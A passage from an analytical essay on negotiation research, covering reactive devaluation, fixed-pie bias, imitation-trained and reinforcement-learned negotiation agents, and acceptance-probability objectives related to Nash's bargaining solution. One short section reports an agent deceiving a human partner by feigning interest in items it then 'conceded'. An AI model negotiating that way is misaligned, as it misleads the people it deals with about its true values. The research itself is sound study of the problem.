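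Political views also mattered. Maoz and colleagues found that Arabs and Jewish "hawks" saw a proposal attributed to Israel's dovish government as relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, while Jewish "doves" did not. The Jewish hawks were on the same national side as the government, so people seem to devalue proposals from those they regard as political opponents as well as from the other party to the negotiation.

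A third study by Maoz and colleagues examined whether people interpret the terms of a proposal differently depending on its author. This is plausible for peace plans, which leave many terms undefined. "Security arrangements", for example, could mean one thing from an ally and another from an enemy. A table of points leaves much less room for interpretation, because if A's table gives 70 points for early delivery, A gets 70 whoever suggests it.

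The fixed-pie belief may make reactive devaluation worse. Bazerman connects the two, since someone who believes in a fixed pie will be suspicious of anything the other side proposes. Suppose A has no table and only a rough idea of what the 80/80 deal is worth. A assumes that B wouldn't propose a deal worth less than 40 to B. If A also believes the total is always 100, it will conclude that the deal is worth at most 60 to A. A might still sign, but it will have undervalued the deal by at least 20 points.

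Bazerman also describes how people devalue a concession once an opponent makes it, reasoning that it can't be very important if the other side is willing to give it up. This is an especially unfortunate response to an integrative trade. When B gives A early delivery, A is right to think that delivery matters little to B, but wrong to value it less as a result, because it is still worth 70 points to A.

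If the alternative is no deal, A would have to mark the 80/80 trade down by more than 40 points before rejecting it. If the alternative is an even split that A values at its full 50, a markdown of more than 30 would be enough. For the 45/90 deal, a markdown of just over 5 points would make A prefer no deal. Reactive devaluation may therefore leave the best trades intact while causing people to reject offers that only slightly exceed what they need.

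The studies of arms control and peace plans don't show how large the markdown is in points. Participants evaluated proposals without having to sign one or live with the result of refusing. The studies are good evidence that an opponent's name distorts ratings. It probably distorts decisions too, but people may look more closely at the terms when they would lose something by refusing.

### Which judgments to train on

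People's offers are probably the most biased, because they combine wrong guesses about the other side with a reluctance to volunteer concessions. If a developer asks negotiators whether the other side would accept a deal, their answers are probably almost as biased, because they depend on the same wrong guesses. Ratings of how fair a deal is, or how good it is for everyone, have the same weakness unless the raters can see how many points each side would get.

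When people know what a deal is worth to them, their decisions to accept or reject it should show little of the bias. The same should be true of ratings that ask only for the rater's own view. Bakker and colleagues, for example, asked people how much they agreed with a statement, which didn't require them to guess what anyone else thought. A vaguer question such as "Is this a good deal?" could bring the bias back, because some raters may try to judge whether the terms are fair instead of whether the deal is good for them.

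Each signed deal in a file of past negotiations reflects both one person's offer and the other's acceptance. People may judge offers soundly, but the file will contain few accepted trades if hardly anyone offered them. To find out whether A would take the 80/80 deal, a developer would probably have to show it to A and ask.

The developer should also record who made each proposal. Suppose people in A's position accept the trade 90% of the time when a mediator suggests it and 60% of the time when B does. A model trained on equal numbers of both kinds of proposal, without data on who made them, would predict a 75% chance of acceptance, which is too low for the mediator's proposals and too high for B's.

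## Do agents trained on human negotiations copy their shortcomings?

Early agents that learned from transcripts of human negotiations missed more good deals than the people they copied. In the founding experiment, 76.9% of deals between people were Pareto-efficient, compared with 49.6% of deals between two imitating agents. If the agents had only copied human mistakes, the two figures should have been close, so part of the shortfall must have another cause.

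### What imitation rewards

Lewis and colleagues trained their word-by-word imitator to make this total as small as possible:

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₀ … xₜ₋₁, g) − α Σ log p(oⱼ | x, g)

Here p is the probability that the model gives to what people wrote or chose, g is the list of items with their values to one negotiator, x is the dialogue, o is the final division, and α sets how much the division counts relative to the dialogue. Both sums penalize the model for giving a low probability to what people wrote or chose. A word adds almost nothing to the total if its probability was near 1, and a great deal if it was near 0.

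Suppose 100 people have negotiated as A, and 80 of them proposed splitting everything while 20 proposed the 80/80 trade. If the model gives the split a probability of p, its penalty is −80 log p − 20 log(1 − p), which is smallest when p is 0.8. The formula doesn't include the trade's extra 60 points of joint value. A model that always proposed the trade would get an infinite penalty, because it would give zero probability to what 80 people did.

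If B accepts every offer, the faithful copy earns an average joint value of 112, the same as the 100 people earned. More generally, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that a model that reproduces the mixture of its teachers' moves can never do better on average than the best teacher.

Developers can change the result by making the model favour its more likely words when it generates text. Lewis and colleagues used a setting that squares each word's probability and then rescales the probabilities so they add up to one. If the same setting applied to whole offers, the split would rise from 80% to 94% of A's proposals and the trade would fall from 20% to 6%. At the most extreme setting, the model would always make the move that was most common among the people it learned from.

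A majority vote can improve on the individual voters. Zhang and colleagues trained two models on chess games between players rated no higher than 1,000 or 1,300, and at a sampling temperature near zero both models played at about 1,500. Weak players blunder in different places, so the vote removes most of the blunders. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) states that the experts' errors must be uncorrelated for this to work. The fixed-pie bias doesn't meet that condition, because many negotiators make the same error about the same kind of deal. If 80 of 100 negotiators split the issues instead of proposing the trade, the vote lowers the average joint value from 112 to 100. If 60 of the 100 had proposed the trade, the vote would have raised it from 136 to 160.

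Imitation can also make an agent too agreeable. Lewis and colleagues point out that accepting an offer is often more probable than any particular counter-offer, because there are fewer ways to say yes. Suppose 40% of people answer an offer with "deal", while 60% make counter-offers in 30 different wordings, each used by 2%. The most likely single reply is "deal", even though most people refused.

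### The founding experiment

In the game of books, hats and balls, the five to seven items are worth a total of 10 points to each player, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Agents trained to imitate human negotiators learned to write fluent messages but were poor negotiators, too willing to compromise.

Lewis and colleagues tried two ways of making the model pursue points. One was reinforcement learning, in which the model negotiated with a fixed copy of the imitator and training strengthened the choices that led to high scores. The other was planning, in which the model drafted ten candidates before each message, simulated five continuations of the conversation for each candidate, and sent the one with the best average score.

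The table gives results for scenarios the models had not seen in training. The last column, the product of the two before it, is the share of all negotiations that ended in an efficient deal.

| Who negotiated | Reached a deal | Efficient, among deals | Efficient, among all negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 80.1% | 76.9% | 62% |
| Two imitators | 87.9% | 49.6% | 44% |
| Reinforcement learning and planning, with an imitator | 94.4% | 74.8% | 71% |
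| Imitator, with a person | 76.5% | 66.2% | 51% |
| Planning only, with a person | 72.1% | 78.3% | 56% |
| Reinforcement learning and planning, with a person | 57.2% | 82.4% | 47% |

Against the imitator, the model with both additions scored 8.3 points to the imitator's 4.2, and three-quarters of its deals were efficient. Against people, a larger share of its deals were efficient, but it reached far fewer of them. Lewis and colleagues attribute the failures to aggressive tactics, such as rephrasing the same demand every turn. People often preferred to walk away with nothing. Counting failures as zero, the model and its human partner earned 8.8 points combined, compared with 10.5 when a person faced the plain imitator.

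Some of the good deals also came from misleading the partner. In one exchange, the two hats were worth 5 points each to the model and everything else was worth nothing. The model first asked for the books as well as the hats, then "conceded" the books and took the hats for 10 points. The person got the books and the ball, worth 6 points to them. The outcome was efficient, but it left the person with a false idea of what the items were worth to the model, which would matter if they negotiated again.

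The results for planning alone are the most informative about imitation. This model was the same trained imitator, with no further learning, and the only change was that it chose among its draft messages by expected points instead of probability. The share of efficient deals with people rose from 66.2% to 78.3%, about the human level. The imitator could therefore already produce the better messages, but it had passed over many of them when choosing by probability.

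### Learning from a biased practice partner

Agents trained by reinforcement learning can still pick up human habits. They are rewarded for points, but they have to practise with a partner that has usually learned from people. In *Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents*, Kwon, Karamcheti and colleagues (2021) describe a second-order effect in which the agent takes on the biases in the human data through its partner's responses.

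Suppose an agent playing A practises with an imitation of B that was trained on records of splits. The imitation accepts a split 90% of the time. Its training data almost never includes an offer of the 80/80 trade, so its response to one is close to random, and it accepts half the time. The agent can then expect 45 points from proposing the split (90% of 50) and 40 from proposing the trade (50% of 80). It learns to split, although a real B would have good reason to take the trade.

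An agent can also learn bad behaviour by practising with a poor partner. The partners in these experiments had few examples of how to respond to an unreasonable demand, and the agents that practised with them learned to repeat an unfair proposal until the partner accepted it. Lewis and colleagues kept the partner fixed because the two models drifted away from human language when both kept learning.

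As a remedy, Kwon and colleagues propose bringing in an expert to help the partner. The system picks out the 500 practice negotiations containing the moves to which the partner's model had given the lowest probability. An expert takes over the partner's side and finishes each conversation. The system then retrains the partner on these examples, and the agent goes on practising with the improved partner. To keep the focus on strategy, the agents exchanged simple moves such as "propose", "insist" and "agree" instead of free text.

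However, the expert in the experiment was simulated by another imitator, trained on the full set of dialogues from Lewis and colleagues, while the agent and its partner started from a deliberately less varied subset. This expert can restore skills that the subset lacked, but it is unlikely to propose trades that the original workers overlooked. Kwon and colleagues hope to eventually use real people, who they say need not be skilled negotiators. If those people have the fixed-pie bias, they would probably help more by accepting or refusing the agent's unusual offers than by suggesting their own.

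Kwon and colleagues also tested their agents on 101 people, each of whom negotiated with every version. The agent with the improved partner did better for itself than an agent whose training alternated between imitation and reinforcement learning, and it reached more efficient deals than an agent trained by reinforcement learning alone. Every version, including the simulated expert, still scored fewer points than its human partners. Kwon and colleagues conclude that people bargain harder than the dialogues in the dataset suggest.

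### Efficient deals with little joint value

Kwon and colleagues found that, in simulated negotiations, agents trained to imitate humans reached a high share of efficient deals, while agents trained with reinforcement learning reached the lowest share. Lewis and colleagues had found the reverse. An efficient deal can be very lopsided, which makes the two results easier to reconcile.

If one player in the game with books and hats gets every item it values and the other gets the rest, the second player can gain more only by taking an item from the first. An agent that always gives in will therefore make many efficient deals. In A and B's negotiation, an agent in A's role that gave B everything B wanted would make the efficient deal worth 10 to A and 100 to B, with a joint value of only 110.

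The imitators' behavior fits this. Kwon and colleagues describe them as passive, with high efficiency but poor scores for themselves, and report that they reached the highest possible joint score in only 7% of negotiations. The other methods reached it in 3% to 6%, so the 7% is no evidence that imitation finds fewer trades than the alternatives. Kwon and colleagues define the measure in a single phrase, so the ranking of the methods is safer to rely on than the exact percentages.

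The partners probably explain much of the remaining difference. Lewis's imitators negotiated with each other, so two agents that were both ready to compromise could settle on a careless division without either pressing for the items that mattered to it. In Kwon's simulations, the imitator faced an expert that was trained on better data and could press for what it valued while the imitator gave way. The same may have happened when Lewis's imitators negotiated with people, since the share of efficient deals rose from 49.6% to 66.2%. Using simple moves instead of free text also removed one way for a negotiation to go wrong. No experiment varied these conditions one at a time, so this explanation is a reasonable guess.

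Rewarding efficiency directly did not solve the problem either. When Kwon and colleagues gave an agent an extra point for each efficient deal, it reached more agreements, but a smaller share of them were efficient. They suspect an all-or-nothing bonus gives the agent too little guidance, because a nearly efficient deal and a terrible one both get no bonus.

### A selfish agent that helped its partner

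In *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023) traced the practice partner's excessive agreeableness to its training data. About 80% of the dialogues that Lewis and colleagues collected end in a deal, so a model trained to imitate them gets few examples of someone walking away. In one conversation that Chawla and colleagues reproduce, the hat was worth 7 of the imitator's 10 points, but it agreed to a division that gave it two books worth nothing to it.

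An agent that practises with such a partner has no reason to learn when to give way. Chawla and colleagues gave some agents a "fair" reward, which subtracted points for any gap between the two sides' scores. They also trained agents against tougher partners, including one that had already learned to be selfish. If a practice conversation reached 20 messages without a deal, both sides got nothing. They trained one agent for each combination of two rewards and three practice partners, and about 100 people negotiated with each of the six agents.

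The most interesting agent cared only about its own score and had practised with a selfish partner. This is how it compared with the standard agent, which had the same reward but had practised with the imitator:

| Result with human partners | Standard agent | Agent with a selfish practice partner |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations without a deal | 19.8% | 9.7% |
| Agent's average points | 5.58 | 5.90 |
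| Person's average points | 4.70 | 6.18 |
| Joint points, counting failures as zero | 10.28 | 12.09 |
| Joint points, deals only | 12.82 | 13.39 |

The person gained much more than the agent did, although the agent's reward gave no weight to the person's score. Chawla and colleagues explain that the agent made concessions because it had learned that it could end with nothing if neither side gave way.

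The evidence is weaker for their claim that it also finds creative solutions that help both sides. Joint points rose by 1.81 in all, and fewer failures alone would account for about 1.3 of them. The deals were worth 0.57 points more, but the standard errors of the two averages are 0.38 and 0.31, so the difference could easily be chance.

One of the paper's examples shows both the progress and its limits. The single book was worth all 10 points to the person, while the ball was worth the most to the agent and each of the three hats was worth 1 point to it. The person suggested splitting "the books". The agent instead proposed taking the ball and two hats and leaving the rest, which gave the person 10 points and the agent 7. This was a good integrative trade, but the person had no use for the third hat, which would have raised the agent's score to 8 without lowering the person's.

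### Better-prepared negotiators

The books-and-hats dialogues may be an especially poor source of trades. In *CaSiNo*, Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues (2021) complain that most of them are exchanges of offers, with little discussion of what anyone needs. They collected another 1,030 dialogues, in which pairs of online workers played campsite neighbours dividing three packages each of food, water and firewood. Before negotiating, the workers watched a training video that advised them, among other things, to discuss their preferences, and they thought up reasons for needing each item. They earned a bonus for every point they scored.

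A package was worth 5, 4 or 3 points to a worker, depending on its priority. Pairs with identical priorities got a joint value of 36 however they divided the packages, while pairs with different priorities could reach 39 or 42. Joint points rose with the room for trade, with a correlation of 0.425, so at least some pairs found trades. If every pair had divided each item about evenly, joint points would have stayed near 36 regardless of the room for trade.

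In one conversation, a worker who needed water most asked what the other wanted and mentioned that their own group did not care much about fires. The other worker needed food most and firewood next. After a few offers, the first worker took all the water and one package of food, and the second took all the firewood and two packages of food. Together they got 41 of the 42 points available.

Workers were not usually this open. In the 396 dialogues that the researchers labelled by strategy, workers asked about the other side's preferences in 377 of 4,615 messages, or about one message per dialogue. They volunteered that they did not need something in 196 messages and argued for their own needs in 964. Asking about preferences was not clearly related to joint points, so asking may achieve little if the answer is vague or nobody acts on it.

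An agent that imitated these better-prepared workers would at least have examples of the questions and disclosures that can lead to a trade. The *CaSiNo* researchers trained models to recognise negotiating strategies but not to negotiate, so their work doesn't show whether an imitator would learn to use those questions and disclosures.

### Copied bias, lost skill or careless workers

The imitators' poor results have at least three possible explanations. The agents may have copied the workers' fixed-pie bias, they may have failed to copy some of the workers' skill, or the workers may not have been trying very hard.

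People missed efficient deals in 23% of their agreements, while pairs of imitators missed them in 50%. If the imitators had only copied human bias, the two rates should be about the same. Favouring the most common moves could have amplified any bias they copied, so some of the extra failures may still come from it. But nobody asked the human workers what they believed about their partners' values, so even the 23% could come from haste or poor arithmetic instead of the fixed-pie bias.

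There is better evidence that the older imitators missed some of the skill in the human dialogues. Yarats and Lewis (2017), in *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, used the same dialogues to train a model that chose the gist of a message before its words. This model was not rewarded for points either, yet it averaged 6.75 points against the older kind of imitator, which averaged 5.33 against a copy of itself. It also sent generic replies such as "deal" or "ok" only 245 times in 1,000 negotiations, compared with 815 for a model that did not separate the two steps.

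The improvement nearly disappeared when the models negotiated with people. The new imitator averaged 5.42 points and the old one 5.30, while people playing other people averaged 6.64. The scores count only one side's points, so an agent can raise its score by conceding less, without finding any new trades. Yarats and Lewis show that better copying helps against a weak opponent, but not that it stops agents from missing trades.

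Lewis and colleagues paid their workers 15 cents per dialogue, with a 5-cent bonus only for a maximal score. A worker who turned 5 points into 9 by asking careful questions earned nothing extra. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, found that such a scheme encourages people to finish quickly and start another game. They paid their own workers 20 cents per point. Better pay might produce better examples, but in the laboratory studies that Warsitzka pooled, joint results were slightly lower where pay depended on performance, so money alone may not be enough.

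Liao and colleagues also unintentionally tested the copying explanation. They had GPT-3.5, a general language model from OpenAI, play the same game against itself. After each round of 500 games, they trained it further on the conversations with above-average scores. In their main experiment, they gave the model no human examples of the game. After ten rounds, it reached a deal in 96.4% of games against itself and 76.5% of games with people.

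| Share of deals that were efficient | Against a copy of itself | With a person |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis's imitator | 49.6% | 66.2% |
| GPT-3.5 after playing itself | 48% | 64% |

(Liao and colleagues give efficient outcomes as a share of all games, 46% and 49%. Dividing by the share of games that ended in a deal makes the figures comparable.)

The two models missed efficient deals almost equally often, although only one had imitated people playing this game. The other, GPT-3.5, had still learned from a great deal of human writing, but the result makes it hard to blame the imitators' failures mainly on the workers' fixed-pie bias. Liao and colleagues found that their model improved mostly by following the rules and completing more games. When they excluded games without a deal, its scores with people did not rise during training.

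They also trained GPT-3.5 on 300 of the original human dialogues. Before any self-play training, this version averaged 5.3 points when negotiating with a copy of itself, about the same as Lewis's much simpler imitators. This suggests a more capable model does not learn much more from these dialogues, although 300 is a small sample.

Most of the gap between imitators and people probably comes from lost skill and the imitators' tendency to choose the most likely reply. The workers' missed deals are harder to explain, because bias and haste look the same in a transcript. A cleaner experiment would train two identical models, one on pairs of negotiators who knew each other's priorities and one on pairs who had to guess, with the same pay for both groups. If only the model trained on the informed pairs proposed trades, the other would have learned to miss them from people.

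### What replaced these agents

Few developers would now build a negotiator by training a small network on a few thousand dialogues from crowd workers. In *Let's Negotiate! A Survey of Negotiation Dialogue Systems*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2024) observe that such training aims only to mimic average human behaviour. They describe newer systems that learn from rewards or give a large language model instructions and perhaps a few examples. General models also have trouble making efficient deals. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) reports that they agree easily but seldom reach the Pareto frontier.

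Developers who still train models specifically for bargaining can replace the human examples with ones generated by other models. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) describes training a model first on negotiations between models, then by reinforcement learning against a fixed opponent, one of the leading general models. This method doesn't use crowd workers, but the agent still practises against a fixed partner. If that partner responds badly to unfamiliar trades, the agent could learn to avoid them, as Kwon and colleagues described for partners that had learned from people.

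## Does the deal most likely to be accepted have to be an efficient one?

An agent that proposes the deal two people are most likely to accept will choose an efficient deal if each person's chance of accepting depends only on what the deal is worth to them and rises with that value. Under those conditions, A and B would get the 80/80 trade even if neither would have suggested it. A real acceptance model can violate these conditions in several ways, some of which could lead the agent to an inefficient deal even if nobody had the fixed-pie bias. The figures for A and B come from assumed acceptance curves, so they illustrate what can go wrong but don't measure how often it does.

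### The objective

Suppose an agent acting as mediator proposes one complete deal, x, and A and B each answer yes or no without hearing the other's answer. Let P_A(x) be the probability that A accepts and P_B(x) the probability that B does. If the two answers are independent, the probability that both accept is

P_A(x) × P_B(x)

and the agent chooses the deal for which this product is highest. Adding the logarithms of the two probabilities gives the same winner. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) applies similar reasoning to training a language model to be both helpful and harmless. After a suitable transformation, the sum of the two scores corresponds to the probability that an answer is good on both counts.

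Maximizing the average of the two sides' acceptance probabilities is different from maximizing the chance that both accept. A deal that A is certain to accept and B is certain to refuse has an average of 0.5 but no chance of being signed. A deal that each side accepts with probability 0.45 has a lower average but about a 20% chance of being signed (0.45 × 0.45). Bakker and colleagues averaged predicted ratings in their main version, which is reasonable for a statement of common ground because no single member can veto it, whereas a deal needs both sides to accept.

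The agent uses probabilities because it doesn't know how much each side will hold out for. A would rather walk away than take less than 40 points, but might refuse even 45 in the hope of something better. *The Probability to Reach an Agreement as a Foundation for Axiomatic Bargaining* (Bastianello and LiCalzi, 2019) describes a mediator in this position, who knows how each person ranks the possible deals but not how good a deal must be for each to accept it.

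### Why the winner is efficient

Let u_A(x) and u_B(x) be what deal x is truly worth to each side. Suppose that the probability P_A is above zero, depends only on u_A, and rises whenever u_A rises, and that the same holds for P_B and u_B.

If the agent's chosen deal x were not efficient, then by definition some other deal y would be better for one side, say A, and no worse for B. A would be more likely to accept y than x, and B would be at least as likely to. Since all the probabilities are positive, the product for y would be larger than the product for x. But the agent chose x because it had the largest product, so x must be efficient.

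If B were certain to refuse both deals, both products would be zero and the improvement for A would make no difference. The proof therefore works only if the winning deal has some chance of success.

The proof doesn't require A and B to understand each other, because each answers only for its own side.

A's and B's answers may not be independent, for instance if both trust the mediator or both have a deadline. Even so, improving a deal for both sides can't lower the chance that both accept, so an inefficient deal can be as likely to be accepted as a deal that is better for both, but never more likely. Bastianello and LiCalzi work out the extreme cases. With the strongest possible positive dependence, the less willing person accepts only when the other does too, so the chance of agreement is the smaller of the two probabilities. If both sides have the same acceptance curve, a deal worth 45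 to A and 90 to B is then only as likely to be accepted as one worth 45 to each, because B's extra points don't make A any more willing, and the 80/80 deal is still more likely to be accepted than either.

A mistake about how the targets depend on each other can change how much each person gets, even when nothing is left over. In one of their examples, a mediator divides a whole cake between two people and knows that the first has the more ambitious target. If the mediator treats the targets as independent, they offer the first person about 71% of the cake, although offering 67% would have the best chance of success.

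### From acceptance to Nash's product

Under one particular assumption about thresholds, the agent's objective becomes a famous formula in economics, the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asked what deal two people should expect to reach if they are rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's tastes. He required, among other things, that they never settle on a deal if another would give both of them more, and that they gain equally if their positions are symmetrical. He proved that the only solution meeting his requirements is the deal that maximizes this product.

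Suppose A's threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 40 and 100 points, and the same is true of B's. A deal worth 50 to A then meets A's threshold one time in six, because 50 is a sixth of the way from 40 to 100. In general, for deals in that range,

P_A(x) × P_B(x) = (u_A(x) − 40)/60 × (u_B(x) − 40)/60

Dividing by 60 twice doesn't change which deal ranks highest, so the agent maximizes (u_A − 40)(u_B − 40), the Nash product. This product is 10 × 10 = 100 for the even split, 50 × 5 = 250 for the lopsided deal worth 90 to A and 45 to B, and 40 × 40 = 1,600 for the 80/80 trade.

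Bastianello and LiCalzi prove more generally that a mediator who satisfies a few consistency conditions, and treats the two people's answers as independent, must rank deals by the product of their acceptance probabilities, which is the chance that both say yes. They present this partly as a way to make sense of Nash's formula, because it is hard to say what multiplying one person's satisfaction by another's means.

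Nash assumed efficiency, reasoning that rational and fully informed people would not pass up available gains. For the agent, efficiency instead follows from how people answer proposals. A and B are not fully informed, so Nash's theory doesn't predict that they will find the trade by themselves, but a mediator can find it for them.

The deal most likely to be accepted need not have the highest joint value. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter nine objects, and in the solution Bill gives Jack a ball that is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack. Bill gains 12 overall and Jack gains 5. If Bill kept the ball, they would gain 14 and 4, which is a higher total (18 instead of 17) but a smaller product (56 instead of 60). Nash's formula selects the deal with the larger product, which here has slightly less joint value but leaves more for the person who gains less.

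An agent acting only for A may make the same choice. If it maximizes A's gain multiplied by the chance that B accepts, and B's threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 100, it is again maximizing (u_A − 40)(u_B − 40), so it proposes the 80/80 trade. Nakayama (1988), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution as Mutual Expected-Utility Maximization*, describes a similar earlier result by Anbar and Kalai for two people who each name a demand after guessing what the other will demand.

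When both sides guess in this way, efficiency is no longer guaranteed. Nakayama notes that for some beliefs the two demands leave part of what is available unclaimed, or add up to more than there is. For example, suppose two people are dividing a pie, and each expects the other to be greedy, putting the chance that the other demands at most a share y at y². Each then demands the share x that maximizes x(1 − x)², which is a third, and a third of the pie goes unclaimed. If each instead expects the other to be modest and puts that chance at √y, each demands two-thirds and there is no deal. A mediator avoids the problem by choosing both shares at once.

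### When almost everything is acceptable

The proof assumes that the chance of acceptance keeps rising as a deal gets better. If A and B accept anything worth at least 40 points, that chance stops rising at 40. Ten of the 27 possible deals then have a score of exactly 1, including the even split and the 80/80 trade. Only three of the ten are efficient, so an agent that picked one of the ten at random would miss a trade 70% of the time.

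Real acceptance is probably more gradual. A common way to model it is the logistic curve:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u − 40)/s))

A person accepts a deal worth 40 points half the time, and the scale s determines how quickly the chance of acceptance rises with the deal's value. A deal worth 50 points has an 88% chance of being accepted if the scale is 5, and a 99% chance if it is 2. The table shows the chance that both sides accept.

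| Deal | Worth to A / B | Thresholds spread evenly from 40 to 100 | Logistic curve, scale 5 | Logistic curve, scale 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split all three issues | 50 / 50 | 0.028 | 0.776 | 0.987 |
| Split delivery and payment, shared location | 55 / 55 | 0.063 | 0.907 | 0.999 |
| A gets delivery, B gets payment, split location | 75 / 75 | 0.340 | 0.998 | above 0.999 |
| A gets delivery, B gets payment, shared location | 80 / 80 | 0.444 | 0.999 | above 0.999 |
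| A gets delivery, split payment, shared location | 90 / 45 | 0.069 | 0.731 | 0.924 |

The 80/80 trade is the most likely to be accepted in every column, as the proof requires. With evenly spread thresholds, it is 16 times as likely to be accepted as the split, but with the steeper logistic curve its probability is only 0.013 higher. An acceptance model can easily be wrong by more than that. Under that curve, if a developer showed the split to 50 pairs like A and B, there would be about a 51% chance that all 50 accepted it, and the data would then give no reason to prefer the trade.

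The agent can miss the gain on the compatible issue even more easily. If it starts from the even split, moving the handover to the location both sides want raises the score from 0.776 to 0.907 on the gentler curve. Once the agent has found the trade, the same change adds only about 0.001, although it is still worth 5 points to each side.

The table also shows that the proof applies only to the deal most likely to be accepted. On both logistic curves, the even split scores higher than the 90/45 deal, even though the 90/45 deal is efficient. A high acceptance score therefore doesn't show that a deal is efficient unless the agent has compared it with the alternatives.

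This failure, known as saturation, doesn't depend on the fixed-pie bias, because perfectly informed people would also cause it if they accepted any deal better than none. It should be worst when the developer records answers to final offers, where refusing means getting nothing. People who can refuse and keep negotiating have more reason to turn down a mediocre deal, so the developer should learn more from their answers about which deals they prefer.

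### When the model has rarely seen a trade

So far we have assumed that the agent has the true probabilities of acceptance. In practice it has to estimate them, and models usually pull estimates for unfamiliar cases towards an average so that a few lucky results don't distort them.

Suppose a simple model starts by assuming that people accept half of all proposals, and gives this assumption the weight of eight observations. In its data, 881 of the 1,000 people who considered the even split accepted it, so the model estimates an acceptance rate of (4 + 881)/(8 + 1,000), or about 0.88. Only two people on each side considered the 80/80 trade. All of them accepted, but the estimate for each side is only (4 + 2)/(8 + 2) = 0.6. The trade scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and the split about 0.77, so the agent proposes the split.

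With these numbers, the model would need 25 acceptances from each side, and no refusals, before it ranked the trade first. An agent that always proposes the deal currently ranked first will never get those acceptances, because it never proposes the trade.

Human bias makes this failure more likely by keeping trades rare in the data, but trades could also be rare in data from unbiased people. The negotiations of Li and colleagues have 3,125 possible deals, so most deals would be rare in any dataset of ordinary size.

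The model makes this mistake only if it treats the trade as unlike the deals it has already seen. If its inputs are the points each side would get, and the developer requires its predictions to rise with those points, it can't rate a deal worth 80 to A below one worth 50. Answers to thousands of ordinary deals would be enough to show that people prefer more points. But outside the laboratory, the developer isn't told how many points each deal is worth to each side.

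*Self-Evolving Agentic Workflows via Semantic Decomposition of Complex Tasks* (2026) describes a bargaining agent with safeguards against thin data. The agent uses its acceptance model to choose offers only if the model has enough examples, predicts later games better than a constant guess would, and predicts that acceptance falls as the agent keeps a larger share. The agent currently falls back on a fixed rule because its data on accepted offers and its data on what happens after a refusal don't cover the same situations. This is sensible, but a fixed rule will produce an unfamiliar trade only if somebody wrote that trade into it.

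The check on the agent's share is right for a game about dividing one sum, but in a negotiation over several issues it would build the fixed-pie bias into the model. When A and B move from the split to the trade, A's total rises from 50 to 80 and B also becomes more likely to accept. The developer should instead check that B becomes more likely to accept as B's own points rise, whatever happens to A's.

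### When the labels measure something else

An acceptance model learns whatever its training labels record. If the labels are people's guesses about the other side, the fixed-pie bias is probably strong in them, and the resulting deal can be much worse than an even split.

Suppose a developer estimates B's acceptance by asking people in A's position whether B would agree, and estimates A's acceptance by asking people in B's position. If both groups are convinced that the two sides' payoffs always add up to 100, the model learns that a deal is less likely to be accepted the better it is for either side.

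On the logistic curve with a scale of 5, this model gives the 80/80 trade a score of 0.0003, because each side thinks the other would get only 20 points. The highest-scoring of all 27 deals gives A the payment terms it wants and B the delivery date it wants, but puts the handover where neither side wants it. Each side gets 20 points from that deal and thinks the other would get 80. If the developer first removes every deal that either side would refuse, the highest-scoring deal left is worth 45 to each, which is still worse for both than splitting everything.

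Few people hold the belief so completely, and few developers would rely on guesses alone, but a small share of bad labels can be enough to cause the same failure. Suppose most labels record people's own decisions and the rest record the other side's guesses. With the same curve, the agent rates the even split as more likely to be accepted than the trade once guesses make up about 12% of the labels. The guesses cause this failure only because people misjudge each other.

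Fairness ratings can mislead the agent even if the raters are unbiased. Suppose the raters know both sides' points and judge fairness by how equal the two totals are. They will give the trade (80/80) and the even split (50/50) the same top rating, so the agent can't learn from these ratings to prefer the trade, even though it gives both sides more.

A developer can also collect the wrong labels by accident. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback in text generation, warns that vague instructions can lead people to judge a slightly different task from the one intended. It also says that people who see one text alone may rate it too highly because they fail to think of better alternatives. Someone who sees only the even split might likewise call it a good deal, correctly judging that it is better than no deal but not thinking of a better one.

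Familiarity may also affect how people rate deals. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), a study of language models that grade writing, cites earlier research that found people rate familiar text higher. If people also prefer familiar deals, they would rate an unusual trade lower than its point value warrants. This is a guess, since judging prose is very different from judging a contract.

Even genuine decisions to accept a deal can depend on more than its worth. *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining* (Keniston, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) studied records of offers in seven settings, including used-car sales, insurance claims, eBay and international tariff talks. People were especially likely to accept an offer halfway between the two most recent offers, and they accepted such offers more often than ones that were slightly better for them.

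The estimated advantage of a halfway offer ranged from 5.7 to 21.9 percentage points, though in two settings, auto-rickshaw rides and housing, it could have been due to chance. The published version, *Splitting the Difference in Incomplete-Information Bargaining* (2024), adds that the other side was less likely to walk away from a halfway offer.

For used cars the advantage was 12 points. On the logistic curve with a scale of 5, an extra 12 points of acceptance per side would be just enough to make A and B's even split as likely to be accepted as the trade. The comparison is rough, because these were mostly negotiations over a single price, and an effect that adds 12 points where people accept 38% of offers would probably add less where they already accept 88%. Still, if people like halfway offers for their own sake, a perfectly accurate acceptance model will learn that preference, and the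 deal most likely to be accepted could be inefficient. People could prefer this customary kind of compromise without being wrong about what the other side wants.

### When the trade is not on the list

The proof guarantees only that the agent's choice is efficient compared with the other deals on its list. If the list contains no version of the trade, the agent can't propose it, even with a perfect acceptance model.

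Many systems make the list by sampling from a model that imitates people. Suppose the list has 16 independent samples, the number of drafts Bakker and colleagues used. If the model produces the 80/80 trade 1% of the time, the list has only about a 15% chance of including it. A 95% chance would require 299 samples. If the model produced the trade 20% of the time, 16 samples would be enough for a 97% chance.

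When the imitated people overlook trades, human bias causes the failure. Unbiased sampling can also fail if there are enough possible deals. A random list of 16 different deals has a 59% chance of including the best of A and B's 27 possible deals, but only a 0.5% chance of including any particular deal out of 3,125.

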